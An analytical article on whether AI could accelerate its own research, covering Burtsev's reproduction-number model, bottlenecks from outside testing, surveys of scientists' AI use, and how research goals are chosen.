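On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5 percent. Reuters (2026) reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* that investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction. These worries had little to do with research results. AI was solving famous mathematical problems that autumn, but investors could not tell from a proof when a data centre would pay for itself.

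In the model, output rises first and then pays for research. For AI labs, the money came first, in expectation of later sales, much as drug companies started work long before the baby boomers reached middle age. That lets a lab do years of research before it has many customers, but a change in expectations can also weaken the loop between output and research before sales fall. Lower share prices would make it harder to raise money for new computers, but labs could keep using the ones they have, so any effect on research would take time to appear.

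### Waiting for the last improvement to arrive

Even a well-funded lab has to wait for each improvement to go through testing and training before it can help with the next. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, includes this delay in a model built around a "reproduction number":

R = χa / σ

- a is how much a gain in AI's research ability would raise later research productivity if none of it were lost on the way.
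- χ is the fraction of that gain which survives evaluation, integration and training, and reaches the next system.
- σ is how quickly further progress becomes harder.

The effect of a small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and fades if R is below 1. With a = 3 and σ = 2, for instance, R exceeds 1 only if more than two-thirds of each gain survives.

Outside error correction would affect χ, because less of the apparent gain reaches the next system when a lab's checker approves changes that do not help. Burtsev points out that χ can be high even with heavy human involvement, if people evaluate and integrate the AI's work efficiently, and that it can be low in a fully autonomous process whose results fail evaluation.

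The length of the delay does not appear in the formula, so slow tests alone cannot push R below 1, but they do limit the speed of growth. The effect of an improvement can grow by at most a factor of R per cycle, however much computing power a lab has. If R is 1.5, the effect takes at least 1.7 cycles to double. That is about ten months with the half-year delay that Burtsev assumes in his main scenarios, nearly three and a half years if outside tests stretch the cycle to two years, and about 26 years with a 15-year test like the one for contraceptives.

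Progress can continue even if R stays below 1. In one of Burtsev's scenarios R never reaches 1, yet AI's help with research still brings superintelligence forward by 22 years. The dates mean little because they depend heavily on a, which nobody has measured. Raising a from 0.5 to 15 shortens the time between human-level AI and superintelligence from 53 years to less than six months. Burtsev chose the values to illustrate different kinds of behaviour.

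Isolation from other labs could matter as much as isolation from customers. Burtsev also models several labs that learn from one another, and finds that the group can be above the threshold even when every lab in it is below. If a lab in such a group stopped learning from its rivals, its progress might stop accelerating even if it kept all its customers.

Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, questions a different assumption. Standard models treat every doubling of researchers as equally useful, no matter how many there already are. But if two teams write the same paper, only one of the papers is useful. He also gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could do that in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, put them in place and test them, probably over several rounds.

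How much this matters depends on how quickly a lab gets better at dividing up its work. If its methods improve as fast as its supply of AI researchers grows, the explosion happens as the standard models predict. If the methods improve more slowly, the explosion happens later. If they improve only enough to sustain steady growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it keep rising. Trammell does not know which case applies to AI research, and proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem to see when they begin to duplicate one another's work.

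AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, since each new copy can start with everything the others know. But copies also share the same biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. The engineers in his factory could test many changes at once with an accurate enough simulator, but they would need measurements from the real production line to check its accuracy.

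### The part that cannot be hurried

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, of which 10 are outside tests that cannot be hurried. If AI does everything else a hundred times faster, the other 90 days shrink to 0.9, and the project takes 10.9 days. That is about 9 times as fast as before. Even if the rest took no time at all, the tests would still take 10 days, so the project could never go more than 10 times as fast. In general,

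overall speed-up = 1 / (p + (1 − p)/s)

where p is the share of time that outside tests take and s is the speed-up of everything else.

| Share of time in outside tests | Everything else 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

A small amount of outside testing therefore slows research only a little at first, but much more as the rest of the work speeds up. If everything else becomes ten times faster, a lab that originally spent 1 percent of its time on tests is less than twice as fast as one that spent 10 percent. If everything else were instant, the first lab would be ten times as fast as the second.

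The table shows how long one project takes, not how many a lab finishes. A lab with enough test equipment could run 1,000 projects at once and get all their results after the same 10 days. This would help with unrelated projects, but not with a series in which each project starts from the result of the last. AI could also reduce the amount of testing. If better predictions halved each project's testing time, the limit would double to 20.

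Many growth models allow much more substitution than this. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson and his co-authors in World Commerce Review, puts the threshold for fully explosive growth at 13 percent of tasks automated. They add that this figure depends on several simplifying assumptions, including that the tasks only people can do don't become bottlenecks. Under that assumption, enough of one kind of work can always make up for a shortage of another. If 90 percent of research were automated work and 10 percent were testing, a hundredfold increase in the automated part would raise total research 63 times (100^0.9) instead of about 9. A millionfold increase would raise it about 250,000 times instead of 10.

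The authors believe that bottlenecks are important in practice, but find that automating new tasks fast enough can offset them. This argument is good for tasks that people do slowly and machines could do quickly, but weaker for a trial that takes years because its effects take years to appear. To avoid waiting, a lab would need a faster measurement that reliably predicted the trial's result, and it would have to run some slow trials to check those predictions.

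Scientists already describe something like this bottleneck. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists, who said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. Yet 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, adds that about 44 percent thought their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection.

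The survey relies on scientists' own impressions, and it recruited them through online panels, which may have attracted heavy users of AI. A growing backlog also doesn't prove that science has slowed, since a laboratory can test as much as ever while its list of ideas gets longer. But 46 percent of the scientists who saved time spent more than a quarter of that time checking the AI's output. Laboratory automation is also still limited. The Stanford data scientist James Zou told Hall that it mostly covers some chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

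Anthropic's figures differ between fields in the same way. Its *How scientists use Claude* (2026) draws on 207,000 research sessions. Radar Digital's *Anthropic: AI could expand scientific output by up to 16 times* (2026) reports that the company estimates about a twofold gain from current technology in computational fields, while laboratory work limits the gain in biology and chemistry.

### Progress at what?

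The most serious omission in these models is whether research aims at the right problems. They usually treat technology as a single quantity that more research increases. Burtsev is unusually explicit about what this quantity contains. To measure capability, he starts from a fixed list of tasks, takes the logarithm of how many times cheaper each task has become, and computes a weighted sum.

Somebody has to choose the tasks and their weights. Suppose the list has only two tasks, speeding up code and advising patients, and AI makes the first 100 times cheaper without improving the second. The same research raises capability by 4.1 if speeding up code has a weight of 0.9, but by only 0.46 if it has a weight of 0.1. A lab's own figures could therefore show an explosion, with R well above 1, even if its list mattered to nobody else.

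In a market, buyers help set the weights by paying more for some things than for others. This method is flawed, and led to more vaccine trials for hepatitis B than for malaria, but an isolated lab would need a substitute. It could use public wage statistics, as OpenAI did for its GDPval benchmark, or a count of preventable deaths. Both would need updating as the world changed.

Choosing which ideas to pursue matters more as ideas become easier to generate. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) argues that scientific agents have to decide where to spend effort even before a candidate reaches a laboratory, based on how plausible an idea is, what resources it would take to pursue, and how much the result would reduce uncertainty. None of these criteria requires a customer, but reducing uncertainty is useful only if the question matters, and people still supply much of that judgement.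 When Google's Co-Scientist generated and ranked biomedical hypotheses, experts chose which ones to test in the laboratory.

In *Claude-shaped science*, the physicist Matthew Schwartz (2026) describes a similar experience. He let Claude look for problems that suited its abilities, and it found links between his exact calculations and ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. The links were often technically correct but scientifically unremarkable until he worked with experts in those fields to steer the project towards questions they cared about.

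Most evidence on how much AI speeds up science comes from work that people have already steered in this way. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Scientists often asked it to suggest directions to explore, but when they were developing a specific research question, they typically supplied the question or idea themselves and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it. A growth model fitted to such research would attribute some progress to effort when it came from asking good questions. It would then predict the same progress for a lab that had no outside help in choosing its questions.
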